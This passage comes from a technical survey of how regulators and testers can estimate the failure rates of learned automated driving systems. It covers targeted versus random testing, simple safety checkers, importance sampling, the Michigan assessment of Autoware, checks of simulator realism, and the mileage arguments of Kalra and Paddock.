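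Hamlet and Taylor wanted testers to keep using partition testing, which they considered the only way to look for catastrophic failures too rare to appear in random tests. They proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code that is likely to be faulty, such as a routine written by the least experienced programmer or changed late in the project. For a learned driving system, testers might concentrate on situations that had few training examples or in which an earlier version failed.

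### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

The number of faults found is a poor measure of how much safer a system has become. E. Adams studied large IBM software systems and found many faults that each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Such faults made up about a third of the total according to Littlewood and Strigini, and over 60% according to Zhao and colleagues. With either figure, engineers could fix a large share of the faults and hardly change how often the software failed.

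Common faults tend to appear first, so reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini show this with data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

A fleet of 10,000 vehicles, each driving 12 hours a day, would still encounter a 5,000-year fault about once a year.

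### When targeted tests win

Frankl and colleagues compared test methods by the failure rate that remained after engineers had repaired whatever the tests revealed. The one-fault model that Zhao and colleagues use for driving is the simplest version of theirs. If the fault causes a failure in a random scenario with probability q, and repairs are always perfect, it survives t random tests with probability

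(1 − q)^t

If each targeted test reveals the fault with probability d, it survives with probability (1 − d)^t. Multiplying either result by q gives the average failure probability that remains. For a fault with q = 10⁻⁴ and 10,000 tests, the results are:

| Kind of test | Chance that one test reveals the fault | Chance that the fault survives | Average failure probability left |
|---|---|---|---|
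| Random | 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Well targeted | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Badly targeted | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

For the same number of tests, targeted testing is more likely to find a fault than random testing if each targeted test has a higher chance of revealing it. If targeted tests cost more, the same budget buys fewer of them, so each one needs a proportionally higher chance. Frankl and colleagues show that when these chances are small, the comparison depends on the number of tests multiplied by the chance that each one reveals the fault. If one carefully designed track test costs as much as 50 random simulations, it has to be more than 50 times as likely as a single simulation to reveal the fault to be the better use of the money.

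Testers rarely know d, but they may know how they have divided their tests. Suppose they run 500 tests on each of 20 kinds of scenario, 10,000 in total, and the fault affects only one kind. Within that kind, they choose concrete scenarios in realistic proportions. The result then depends on how common that kind is on the road:

| Share of driving situations | Chance that one test of this kind reveals the fault | Fault survives 500 tests of this kind | Fault survives 10,000 random tests |
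|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 37% |
| 5% | 1 in 500 | 37% | 37% |
| 20% | 1 in 2,000 | 78% | 37% |

The two methods do equally well when the affected kind makes up one twentieth of driving, because random sampling then also gives it about 500 tests. The even spread does better when the share is smaller. Random sampling does better when it is larger, because the even spread then uses too many tests on the other 19 kinds.

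When software has several faults, the better method can change during testing. Frankl and colleagues give an example with 20 faults. One causes a failure in 1 of 1,000 random uses, and each of the other 19 causes a failure in 1 of 10,000. The targeted tests are good at finding the large fault but have almost no chance of finding the small ones.

After 400 tests, random testing has a 69% chance of having produced a failure, compared with 64% for targeted testing. But the average failure probability of the program is lower after targeted testing, at 0.00226 compared with 0.00250, because any failure it finds leads to the repair of the large fault. The two averages are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, random testing has reduced the failure probability to 0.0007, with about seven of the 19 small faults left, while targeted testing has typically found none of them and the failure probability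 is still 0.0019.

Targeted tests can also appear to succeed while doing little to improve reliability. Frankl and colleagues describe a "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and fixing faults that almost never matter in use. A developer's long list of repaired faults is therefore weak evidence of safety unless it includes how often each fault would have caused a failure on the road.

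The model ranks faults only by frequency, as Frankl and colleagues acknowledge. A regulator would have to apply it separately to each level of severity, because a rare fatal fault may deserve more tests than a common harmless one. The model also assumes perfect repairs, which is doubtful for a learned driving system. Retraining the network on failed cut-ins may remove one fault and create another, since it changes weights that the network also uses in other situations.

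### The limit on very low failure rates

Targeted tests may make a system extremely reliable, but only random tests can show that it is. The number required soon becomes impractical, even for ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

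In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a similar target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would fail on average once in ten billion hours. Seeing one failure would take, on average, over a million years with a single copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. One failure is also far too few for a good estimate.

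Some researchers hoped to avoid this wait by extrapolating from the improvement after each repair. Butler and Finelli tried this with an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.08% between the first and sixth repairs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but it would take about 340,000 years just to find the last of the 23 faults.

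Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what an assessor can expect after a period without failures. If the assessor has no earlier evidence, the chance that the system will run for another t hours without failing, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running for the next 1,000 hours without one, but only a 1% chance of doing so for the next 99,000. An assessor who wants to claim much higher reliability needs strong evidence from other sources, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a developer's good record or methods could provide enough.

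Car regulators have an easier target than aircraft regulators. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles driving 12 hours a day would take 250 days to complete the 30 million clean hours needed for the EU's indicative figure, and about 68 years to complete the hours needed for the aircraft figure of 10⁻⁹. But the public would bear the risk during those 250 days, and the developer could not significantly change the software.

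Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive few inputs and can be tested much faster than real time. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing for the flight target would take 1.3 years instead of over a million years. Driving simulators can also run tests faster than real time. If a scenario occurs once an hour and takes one second to simulate, 1,000 computers can run 30 million of them in just over eight hours. Whether the results apply to the road depends on the simulator.

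The limit therefore depends on the claim. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, although doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. For example, showing a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per scenario takes only about 30,000 tests without a failure.

Sifakis makes the stronger claim that failure rates around 10⁻⁸ per hour are currently impossible to achieve with AI components. The statistical argument does not establish this. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some complex products have been extremely reliable, such as American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. People knew how reliable these products were only because many copies had been in use. A learned driving system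 could likewise meet its target without anyone being able to show it before approval.

Regulators have had to approve systems under this kind of uncertainty before. *Design for Validation*, a paper on aircraft computers, describes how the British Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depends on software to fly. The paper quotes the authority's head of avionics as conceding that the authority could not fully verify that software.

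### A simple checker for a learned driver

Engineers who cannot verify a learned driver could add a much simpler checking program that they can verify. The learned driver proposes an action, and the checker brakes if that action violates one of a few fixed rules, such as the minimum distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. *Design for Validation* similarly recommends designing aircraft systems so that their reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody can determine accurately.

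Suppose an automated vehicle is approaching a stopped car at 20 metres per second. The checker can start braking within half a second and decelerate the vehicle by at least 6 metres per second squared. The vehicle then travels at most 10 metres before the brakes act and 33.3 metres while they do, for a total of 43.3 metres. If the checker always intervenes while the gap is still at least that long, an engineer can prove that the vehicle stops in time, whatever the learned driver proposes. The proof is short because it does not involve the learned driver's weights.

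This assumes that the brakes work that well and that the checker has an accurate distance to the car. If the measured distance can be up to 2 metres too long, the engineer can set the checker to intervene at a measured 45.3 metres instead. No margin helps if the sensors don't detect the car at all. The checker would then correctly apply its rule for an empty road, and the vehicle would hit the car unless the learned driver braked.

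The chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how such an arrangement can lead to a simple calculation of confidence. In its basic form, for a system that stays safe if either part works, the calculation is

chance of failure ≤ chance that the learned driver fails × chance that the checker is imperfect

If the learned driver fails in one of every 10,000 dangerous situations, and an assessor puts the chance that the checker has any fault at 1%, then the chance that the complete system fails in a dangerous situation is at most one in a million. Showing this by testing the complete system would take about three million tests without a failure. Only about 30,000 are needed if the learned driver is tested alone, but the assessor must also justify the 1% figure.

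However, "imperfect" here covers anything that could ever make the checker fail on the road, including its sensors. A checker whose radar misses one stopped car in 100,000 is certainly imperfect, so the second factor is 1 and the calculation supports no failure rate lower than the learned driver's own, one in 10,000. To claim a lower rate, the assessor has to estimate how often the driver and the checker fail together.

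If two driving systems share the same perception system, they will miss the same car. Giving them separate sensors helps, but probably less than multiplying the two systems' failure rates suggests. Littlewood and Strigini explain why, using the example of programs that different teams write for the same task. Some inputs are hard for every team, so when one program fails, the other is more likely to fail too.

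For example, suppose 1% of encounters happen in fog, where the driver and the checker each miss one car in 100, and that neither misses any in clear weather. If their errors within fog are unrelated, both miss the same car in one of every 10,000 foggy encounters, which is one in a million encounters overall. Multiplying their overall miss rates of one in 10,000 each gives one in 100 million, which understates the joint rate by a factor of 100 even without any correlation within fog.

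A checker also adds failures of its own. If it brakes for a car that isn't there, the vehicle behind may hit the autonomous vehicle, so the regulator has to count unnecessary interventions too. Intervening earlier leaves more room for measurement errors but makes unnecessary braking more frequent.

The proof also covers only the rules in the checker. A rule about the car ahead does not stop the vehicle from passing a cyclist too closely. To enforce a rule about cyclists, the checker has to recognise them, measure the gap beside them and allow for a sudden swerve. Each such rule makes the checker depend more on perception and prediction, the parts of driving that led engineers to use machine learning.

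A regulator could ask the manufacturer to list every assumption in the proof, with a test and a maximum failure rate for each. Braking on wet roads and errors in measured distance are fairly easy to test on a track. The rate at which the driver and the checker miss the same object is much harder to measure, and most of the testing should focus on it.

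## Estimating rare failures with weighted sampling and simulation

A system that fails once in a million encounters will almost certainly pass 1,000 random tests, and so will one that fails ten times as often. With importance sampling, testers can distinguish them using far fewer tests than random sampling needs. They sample dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road, then weight the results to correct for this. They usually have to run these tests in a simulator, so the estimate also depends on how well the simulator matches the road.

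### Weighting each result

Suppose that one cut-in in 10,000 is dangerous because the gap is short and closing fast. In 1,000 random cut-ins, testers would probably see none of these. They therefore draw half of their tests from the dangerous cut-ins and half from the ordinary ones, and give each result a weight:

weight = how often the situation occurs in real driving / how often it occurs in the tests

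The weight is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 for a dangerous cut-in and 0.9999/0.5, or about 2, for an ordinary one. To estimate the failure probability per scenario, the testers add up the weights of the failed tests and divide by the total number of tests. If the system fails 50 of the 500 dangerous cut-ins and none of the ordinary ones, the estimate is

50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 10⁻⁵

or one failure in 100,000 cut-ins. This is what one would expect of a system that fails a tenth of the dangerous cut-ins, when those are one in 10,000.

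The raw pass rate in this example is 95%, but it does not estimate road risk, because it depends on how many dangerous cut-ins the testers chose to include. With 900 dangerous cut-ins and 100 ordinary ones, the same system would have scored about 91%, while the weighted estimate would still have been 10⁻⁵. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that scenarios chosen to expose failures do not directly estimate how often those failures occur in operation. If testers pick cases that look hard without recording how likely each was to be picked, nobody can work out the weights afterwards.

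The possible saving is very large. The random error in an estimate depends mainly on how many failures the testers see, and about 100 failures give an error of 10%. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, seeing 100 failures takes about 100 million random tests. If the testers can make failures appear in 1% of runs, it takes about 10,000. (The 10% is one standard error, so the estimate falls within 10% of the truth about two times in three. For 19 times in 20, both numbers of tests roughly quadruple.)

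This ideal case assumes that every failure has the same weight. If one failure in 100 has 100 times the weight of the others, testers need about 255,000 runs instead of 10,000, because the estimate depends heavily on how many of these high-weight failures they happen to see.

It also assumes that the testers know where the failures are. In the cut-in example, the system passed all 500 ordinary cut-ins. Those passes alone show, with 95% confidence, only that it fails fewer than 0.6% of ordinary cut-ins, a bound 600 times the weighted estimate. A single failure among them would have raised the estimate from 10⁻⁵ to about 0.002. The lower estimate is therefore convincing only with other evidence that the system handles ordinary cut-ins safely, which a regulator can't take for granted with a learned driving system.

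### When the sampling misses a fault

Suppose a system has two faults. One causes one failure per million encounters, during fast cut-ins. The other causes nine per million, when a lorry throws up spray. The true failure probability is therefore 10⁻⁵. The testers know only about the cut-ins and concentrate on those, so the spray failure occurs in only one test in a million.

In 99 out of 100 campaigns of 10,000 tests, no spray failure will occur. The estimate will then be about 10⁻⁶, ten times too low, and its standard error will look small because the tests include plenty of cut-in failures. In the remaining campaign, one spray failure with a weight of 9 will raise the estimate to about 9 × 10⁻⁴, which is 90 times too high.

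*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) recommends importance sampling for safety-critical systems because it is unbiased. It is unbiased here, since the average over many campaigns would be 10⁻⁵. But a regulator sees only one campaign, and it will probably be one of the 99. If the testers leave out spray altogether, even the average is wrong.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) shows that two established methods for automatically searching for dangerous situations can also underestimate the failure probability without any sign of trouble. One of them, the cross-entropy method, repeatedly shifts the sampling towards the worst results so far, so it can settle on one group of failures and never sample another. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues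 (2021) call such undetected errors dangerous and aim for a guaranteed upper bound on the failure probability instead. They train a neural network to outline the region where failures occur, then estimate the probability of that region.

The 2020 version of this guarantee assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means roughly that a system that fails a test also fails every test that is at least as hard in all respects. For example, a system that collides when the gap is 10 metres should also collide at 8 metres if everything else is equal. The learned autopilots that Li and colleagues tested were not this consistent, so a regulator should ask for evidence that the assumption holds before accepting such a bound for a learned driving system.

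A simpler safeguard is to draw some of the tests at random from ordinary driving. If a tenth of them are drawn this way, no result can have a weight above 10, which limits how much a surprise failure can distort the estimate. The random tests can also reveal common faults that the other tests miss. In a campaign of 10,000 tests, the 1,000 random ones would almost certainly expose a fault that affects 1% of encounters, but they would have less than a 1% chance of catching the spray fault.

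The weights can also be wrong. If dangerous cut-ins are three times as common as the testers think, the estimated failure rate will be about a third of the true rate. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), accelerated methods typically need fully specified prior assumptions, detailed operating data or validated simulation models. An assessor with only coarse driving logs may be unable to calculate reliable weights.

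### From single manoeuvres to whole drives

Earlier work on accelerated testing mostly dealt with one kind of situation at a time. In 2020, Feng and colleagues ranked cut-ins by how often each occurs multiplied by how likely it is to cause a crash, so that testers could concentrate on those that contribute most to the risk. For systems that are slow to simulate, *Bayesian Safety Validation* fits a fast statistical model to a small number of runs, then applies importance sampling to that model. This saves computing time, but the estimate can miss any failure that the model does not predict.

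Weighted sampling is harder to use on whole drives because the weights from each moment multiply. If testers make another driver's action twice as likely at each of 20 moments, a drive in which the driver takes that action every time has a weight of less than one in a million. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer write that existing methods do not scale to long sequences of decisions in complex surroundings (*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, 2024). Their method adapts the sampling to the situation at each moment. On four simulated systems, it gave more accurate estimates than random sampling or earlier importance sampling methods.

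The University of Michigan's safety assessment applies importance sampling to complete drives through simulated city traffic. Liu and colleagues published a first version in 2025 and a revised one in two parts in October 2026. The assessment's Behavioral Competency Test, called the Driver Licensing Test in 2025, checks the 14 driving skills described earlier, one at a time, and its Driving Intelligence Test estimates a crash rate. Both tests treat the vehicle as a black box, so an outside body could run them without the manufacturer's code.

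### How the Michigan researchers chose their tests

For the competency test, the researchers extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public set of driving recordings and calculated how hard the vehicle behind would have to brake in each possible cut-in. They sorted the cut-ins into five levels of risk. A high-risk case requires harder braking than about 99% of the human responses in the recordings, and a medium-risk case requires harder braking than 90% to 99%. The researchers left out trivial cases and those where no vehicle could avoid a collision, and sampled the high-risk cases most densely.

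Liu and colleagues do not weight the results or use them to estimate a crash rate because, they explain, the competency test is meant to establish whether the vehicle avoids every avoidable collision. Even a high pass rate therefore doesn't directly show how often the vehicle would crash on the road.

The Driving Intelligence Test does use weights. The tested vehicle drives laps of a simulated version of Mcity, the university's test site, which has six intersections with traffic lights and three roundabouts. The other vehicles normally behave like human drivers. At each moment, the software identifies the vehicle most likely to cause a crash. For each action a vehicle might take, it multiplies the probability that a human driver would take that action by the estimated chance that it would lead to a collision. It then makes the dangerous actions of the identified vehicle more likely, without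 changing how the rest of the traffic behaves.

In the 2025 version, the researchers multiplied the probability of each predicted collision by 3,000, capping the result at 0.1 at intersections and 0.01 elsewhere. Suppose a driver at an intersection would normally run a red light one time in 100,000. In the test, this happens 3% of the time. If no other probability is changed, a lap in which it happens has a weight of 1/3,000, and a lap in which it doesn't has a weight of about 1.03. At a roundabout, the cap would limit an equally rare error to 1%, with a weight of 1/1,000.

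### Results for Autoware

The system under test was Autoware.Universe. Its simulated operational design domain consisted of city streets with a 30 mph limit, by day and in sunny or cloudy weather. It passed six of the 14 skills in both versions of the competency test, but not the same six:

| Skill | 2025: cases with a collision | 2026: number of cases | 2026: runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
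| Respond to a cut-in | 14 of 46 | 36 | 0% |
| Follow another vehicle | 0 of 40 | 40 | 0% |
| Respond to a vehicle drifting in from the next lane | 7 of 46 | 36 | 0% |
| Respond to an oncoming vehicle in its lane | 51 of 51 | 51 | 71% |
| Go straight while an oncoming vehicle turns left | 21 of 57 | 99 | 56% |
| Turn left across traffic | 0 of 53 | 91 | 2.6% |
| Go straight while another vehicle turns right | 39 of 72 | 72 | 2.8% |
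| Turn right | 11 of 37 | 37 | 32% |
| Respond to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk | 26 of 33 | 33 | 79% |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 0 of 50 | 50 | 0% |
| Merge into a roundabout | 0 of 40 | 40 | 6.7% |
| Respond to a vehicle merging into a roundabout | 55 of 74 | 74 | 46% |
| Pass a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane | 0 of 84 | 84 | 0% |
| Obey a traffic light | 0 of 40 | 40 | 0% |

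A regulator who saw only the total, six out of 14 in both years, would miss that two skills changed from fail to pass and two from pass to fail. One possible reason is that the researchers changed how they chose cases. In 2025 they divided each scenario into cells and tested the centre of each, whereas in 2026 they chose enough cases to reach a stated confidence level, under the assumption about similar cases discussed earlier. But the number of cases was the same for ten of the 14 skills, and some of those results changed too. When another vehicle turned right, Autoware had collisions in 39 of 72 cases in 2025. In 2026 it had six collisions in 216 runs, so at most six of the 72 cases involved one. Changes in the software, the simulator or the details of the cases could have contributed.

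The 2026 version also grades how cautiously the vehicle behaved when it didn't crash, from aggressive to ultra-conservative, but these grades don't affect whether it passes. Autoware overreacted to cut-ins in 81% of runs. It passed the test with a vehicle drifting in from the next lane, but it behaved aggressively as the other vehicle approached in 51% of runs.

In the Driving Intelligence Test, Liu and colleagues ran about 3,500 laps, using about 936 hours of computing time. They estimated that Autoware crashes 3.01 × 10⁻³ times per mile, or once every 330 miles, which is about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile. The 2026 version of the study has the same crash rate, number of laps and computing time as the other version, so it probably reports the same laps, although its competency results are different.

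The laps also revealed faults the researchers had not been looking for. In a small roundabout, another vehicle edged in at a particular angle, and Autoware planned a new path and then stopped permanently. Its developers fixed this fault after the researchers reported it. Autoware also kept going when it had the right of way, even if another vehicle was clearly not going to stop, which led to several crashes. At an intersection, it stopped in the middle of a left turn to yield to a vehicle facing a red light, because its predictions did not account for traffic lights.

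According to the 2025 version, the estimate excludes laps in which the vehicle got stuck. This is reasonable for a crash rate, but it means the roundabout fault would not have counted against Autoware. A regulator would need a separate limit for vehicles that block the road.

### How far to trust the crash rate

Liu and colleagues checked their simulated traffic by comparing how often human drivers crashed in it with Michigan's crash records for 2016 to 2021. The simulation produced 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, 2% below the real figure, and similar proportions of each type of crash. They say this confirms that the simulation is realistic, but they had used the same records to set how often the simulated drivers make mistakes, such as failing to notice a nearby car. That adjustment should produce close agreement, so the match is weak evidence that the traffic is realistic in other ways. Comparing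 the simulation with crashes from another period or another city would be a stronger check.

Even then, the crash rate of human drivers wouldn't show how people react to an automated vehicle. If Autoware brakes more often than a person would, how often it is hit from behind in the simulation depends on how well the simulated drivers cope with unexpected braking.

The estimate also leaves out perception. The researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of all other road users, a simplification they acknowledge, so it could not fail to detect a pedestrian or miscalculate a distance. Autoware might well crash more often if it had to rely on its own sensors.

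Another weakness is that the software identifies dangerous moments by estimating how likely a human driver would be to crash, so it makes situations that are hard for people more frequent. A learned driving system may fail in a situation that people find easy, such as passing an advertisement that shows a cyclist. As with the spray fault, the test would include that situation only as often as the simulation normally produces it, which may be never.

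None of this is likely to explain a thousandfold difference from human drivers, and Autoware is clearly unsafe in these conditions. But a system that crashes every 330 miles is easy to assess, because random simulated driving would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. For a system as safe as the average human driver, 100 crashes would take about 33 million miles, and the estimate would depend much more on the weights and on how well the simulator reproduces rare events. The Autoware result shows that the method can identify a bad system, which is much easier than confirming that a system is good.

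The researchers also tried both tests on a real track, mainly to show that they were practical. A Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software faced a robotic dummy car turning left across its path and a dummy child crossing away from a crosswalk. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five of each. Even if these had been a random sample, ten passes would show only that the failure rate was below about 26%. A Lincoln MKZ running Autoware drove around the real Mcity among virtual vehicles and hit one that ran a red light.

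### Checking the simulator against the road

A simulator can give a regulator what Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence or false alarms. If the simulated road is always dry, a system that brakes too late in the rain will pass, which creates false confidence. A false alarm occurs when a good system fails because simulated pedestrians walk into the sides of cars. Running more simulations doesn't correct either error. If a simulator produces only half of the real failures, more runs will make its estimate more precise, but the estimate will still be half the true rate.

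Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical check of whether simulated and real tests give similar failure rates. The assessor chooses how large a difference to tolerate and how confident to be that the true difference is smaller. In their worked example, the tolerance is 2 percentage points, the required probability is 0.95, and a near miss counts as a failure:

| | Scenarios | Near misses | Rate |
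|---|---|---|---|
| On the road | 500 | 17 | 3.4% |
| In the simulator | 2,000 | 45 | 2.25% |

The difference is 1.15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.88. Assuming the difference is normally distributed, Zhao and colleagues calculate a probability of 0.83 that it is within 2 points. This is less than 0.95, so the simulator fails the check.

The researchers next run more simulations. With 4,000 scenarios and 102 near misses, the probability rises to 0.91, which is still not enough. Most of that rise is because the simulated rate happens to be higher this time, at 2.55%. If it had stayed at 2.25%, the probability would have been only about 0.84, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios. The researchers then improve the simulator and run another 2,000 scenarios. These produce 58 near misses, a rate of 2.9%, and the simulator narrowly passes.

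Adjusting a simulator until it passes weakens the check. The developers know that the target is 3.4%, and they can reach it by making simulated drivers a little more aggressive, whether or not driver behavior caused the difference. The target is also uncertain, since 17 near misses in 500 scenarios are consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 5.4%. If the true rate is 5.4%, the developers will have tuned their simulator to a sample with unusually few near misses. The regulator should therefore repeat the check with road scenarios that the developers have not seen.

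A simulator can also fail this check when its near-miss rate exactly matches the road's. If both rates are 3.4%, the simulator would pass only about 40% of the time with 500 road scenarios and 2,000 simulated ones. Raising that to 90% would take about 1,100 road scenarios and 4,400 simulated ones. With too few road scenarios, developers will often have to change simulators that had nothing wrong with them.

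After the simulator passes the check, Zhao and colleagues run 50,000 scenarios in it and find 1,415 near misses. The 95% confidence interval for the simulator's near-miss rate is narrow, from about 2.7% to 3.0%. But the check allowed the simulator and road rates to differ by up to 2 percentage points, so the rate on the road could be as high as about 4.8% and still be consistent with the check.

### Rare failures and matching totals

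This kind of check is of little use for the failures that matter most. If neither the 500 road scenarios nor the 2,000 simulated ones include a collision, the two collision rates are identical and the formula gives a standard error of zero. The simulator then passes with complete certainty at any tolerance, even if it cannot produce collisions at all. Yet 500 road scenarios without a collision show only that the collision rate on the road is below about 0.6%.

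Zhao and colleagues warn that when failures are rare, small samples will generally contain none, and the normal distribution no longer applies. They conclude that trust in a simulator must also come from the quality of its physical models and development, but leave open how to combine this evidence with the test results. For example, a developer could compare simulated and real braking distances on wet roads, or how often simulated and real radar stop detecting a motorcycle. These comparisons do not require collisions, but the complete simulator may still be wrong even if its components are accurate.

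Matching failure rates can also hide differences in which tests fail. To find these, testers have to run the same scenarios in both settings. In this invented example, they run 1,000:

| | Passes on the road | Fails on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in the simulator | 985 | 5 |
| Fails in the simulator | 5 | 5 |

The failure rate is 1% both on the road and in simulation, and the results agree in 99% of scenarios, but the simulator misses half of the real failures. A simulator that reported a pass in every scenario would miss all of them and still agree with the road results 99% of the time.

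Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies on the gap between simulation and reality, of which 179 tried to reduce it. Only 61 used measures from at least two of four groups, which cover sensors, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. They could not determine how many studies traced a simulator error through the system's behaviour to a changed test result. A more realistic image matters little to a regulator if the vehicle still brakes at the same moment, but a delay of a tenth of a second can turn a pass into a collision. They call for benchmarks that report measures from all four groups, both for routine scenarios and for those near the border between pass and fail.

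Agreement between several simulators does not prove their results are correct either, because they may share an error, such as the same simplified model of tyres. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that tests with a shared modelling error are not independent evidence, however many there are.

### Simulators that learn from recordings

Many newer simulators use recorded drives to learn what roads look like and how people behave on them. They can recreate a real street in detail, which is especially useful for end-to-end systems that take camera images as input and can't use a list of nearby vehicles instead. Liu and colleagues suggest using such tools to add the sensors their own test lacks. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has announced a model that can generate data for several sensors at once.

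A simulator must be accurate beyond the recorded drives, because the tested system may act differently from the recorded driver. For example, the recorded driver may brake for a cut-in, while the tested system moves into the next lane. The simulator must then generate a view from a position where no camera has been, and model whether the driver behind will brake. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that matching the recording does not show that the simulator is accurate once the vehicle leaves the recorded path. They would test the generated views, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time and agreement between sensors.

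They also want testers to use different data for this evaluation than for training the simulator or the driving system. If both were trained on recordings with no overturned lorries, the driving system may not recognise one and the simulator is unlikely to produce one, so the test would probably miss the failure.

Lambertenghi and colleagues note that simulated and real inputs that look alike can produce different responses inside a learned component. Images that look realistic to a person therefore don't show that the driving system will treat them like real ones. A new version of the simulator may be more accurate on motorways but less accurate at junctions, and a retrained driving system may be sensitive to errors that did not affect the old one. After either kind of update, the regulator needs new comparisons between simulation and reality for whatever the update affects.

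### Combining a few road tests with many simulations

Road tests are realistic but expensive, and cheaper simulations may be biased. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two without requiring the simulator to be accurate. Testers run some scenarios both on the road and in the simulator, and many more in the simulator alone.

Suppose that in 100 road tests the vehicle's smallest gap to another car is 10 metres on average. In simulations of the same 100 tests, the average is 9 metres. In 1,000 further simulations, it is 8.5. The road tests were apparently a little easier than usual, by about half a metre, so the testers correct the road average from 10 to 9.5 metres. The simulator's own error of one metre cancels out, because the testers only use differences between simulated results. In general,

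estimate = road average + β × (average of the extra simulations − average of the paired simulations)

where β is larger the better the simulator predicts the road results. In the example it is 1. With n paired tests, k extra simulations and a correlation of ρ between simulated and real results, the best choice of β multiplies the variance of the road average by

1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)

Luo and colleagues, who work mainly at the chipmaker NVIDIA, tried this on real drives through intersections. They used 138 drives, a simulated reconstruction of each and 781 further simulations. For the closest distance to another vehicle, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%. Road tests alone would have needed 807 drives to be as precise.

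The number of real tests saved depends on the correlation between simulated and real results. In an experiment with a four-legged robot, this correlation was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulations were almost no help. Luo and colleagues then trained a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the commands given to the robot. This raised the correlation to 0.62, enough to make 145 real tests as useful as 200 without simulation. Testers have to set aside some of their paired tests to train such a model, so it only helps if it raises the correlation enough to make up for losing those tests.

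The method estimates averages, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that an average may not capture rare dangers. A vehicle could keep a comfortable distance on average and still hit one car in 100,000. If the testers record only whether each drive ended in a collision, and none of the 138 drives did, they have no correlation to measure and the estimate is zero. Even if a sixfold saving applied to rare failures, it would only reduce 30 million road tests to five million.

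The method also assumes that both the road tests and the extra simulations are random samples of the driving being evaluated. Luo and colleagues note that testers tend to collect interesting or dangerous drives instead, and suggest that importance weights might correct for this. Until the method has a track record with such weights, a regulator could use it for frequent events, such as short following distances, because a few hundred road tests are enough to measure how well the simulator predicts them.

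## Adding earlier evidence, road experience and software updates

Deaths are too rare for a few hundred road tests to reveal much about them. A regulator can also use what engineers had good reason to believe about the design before testing and what happens once the vehicles carry the public, but each software update weakens both kinds of evidence.

### How many miles it takes

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than that of American drivers. In 2013, crashes killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. By the zero-failure formula, autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this at 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

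That is the easiest case. Estimating the rate, or showing an improvement, takes far more driving:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after driving with no such events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
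| The rate is lower than the human rate, when it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileages in the last row give a vehicle that is 20% safer than human drivers an 80% chance of showing it. With 5 billion miles, the vehicle would have only a 50% chance of showing that its death rate is lower. A vehicle that is just 5% safer would need 215 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing this.

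Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot demonstrate a vehicle's safety before release through test driving alone. They considered these figures optimistic because the calculation treats the human death rate as exact and fixed. That rate had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, so a vehicle that matched human drivers when testing began could be worse than them by the time it ended.

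### Objections to the calculation

Crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles of driving can provide some evidence about their rates. Kalra and Paddock agreed that crash rates could feasibly be measured. But a low injury rate shows that the death rate is low only if the ratio between the two is known for the system being tested.

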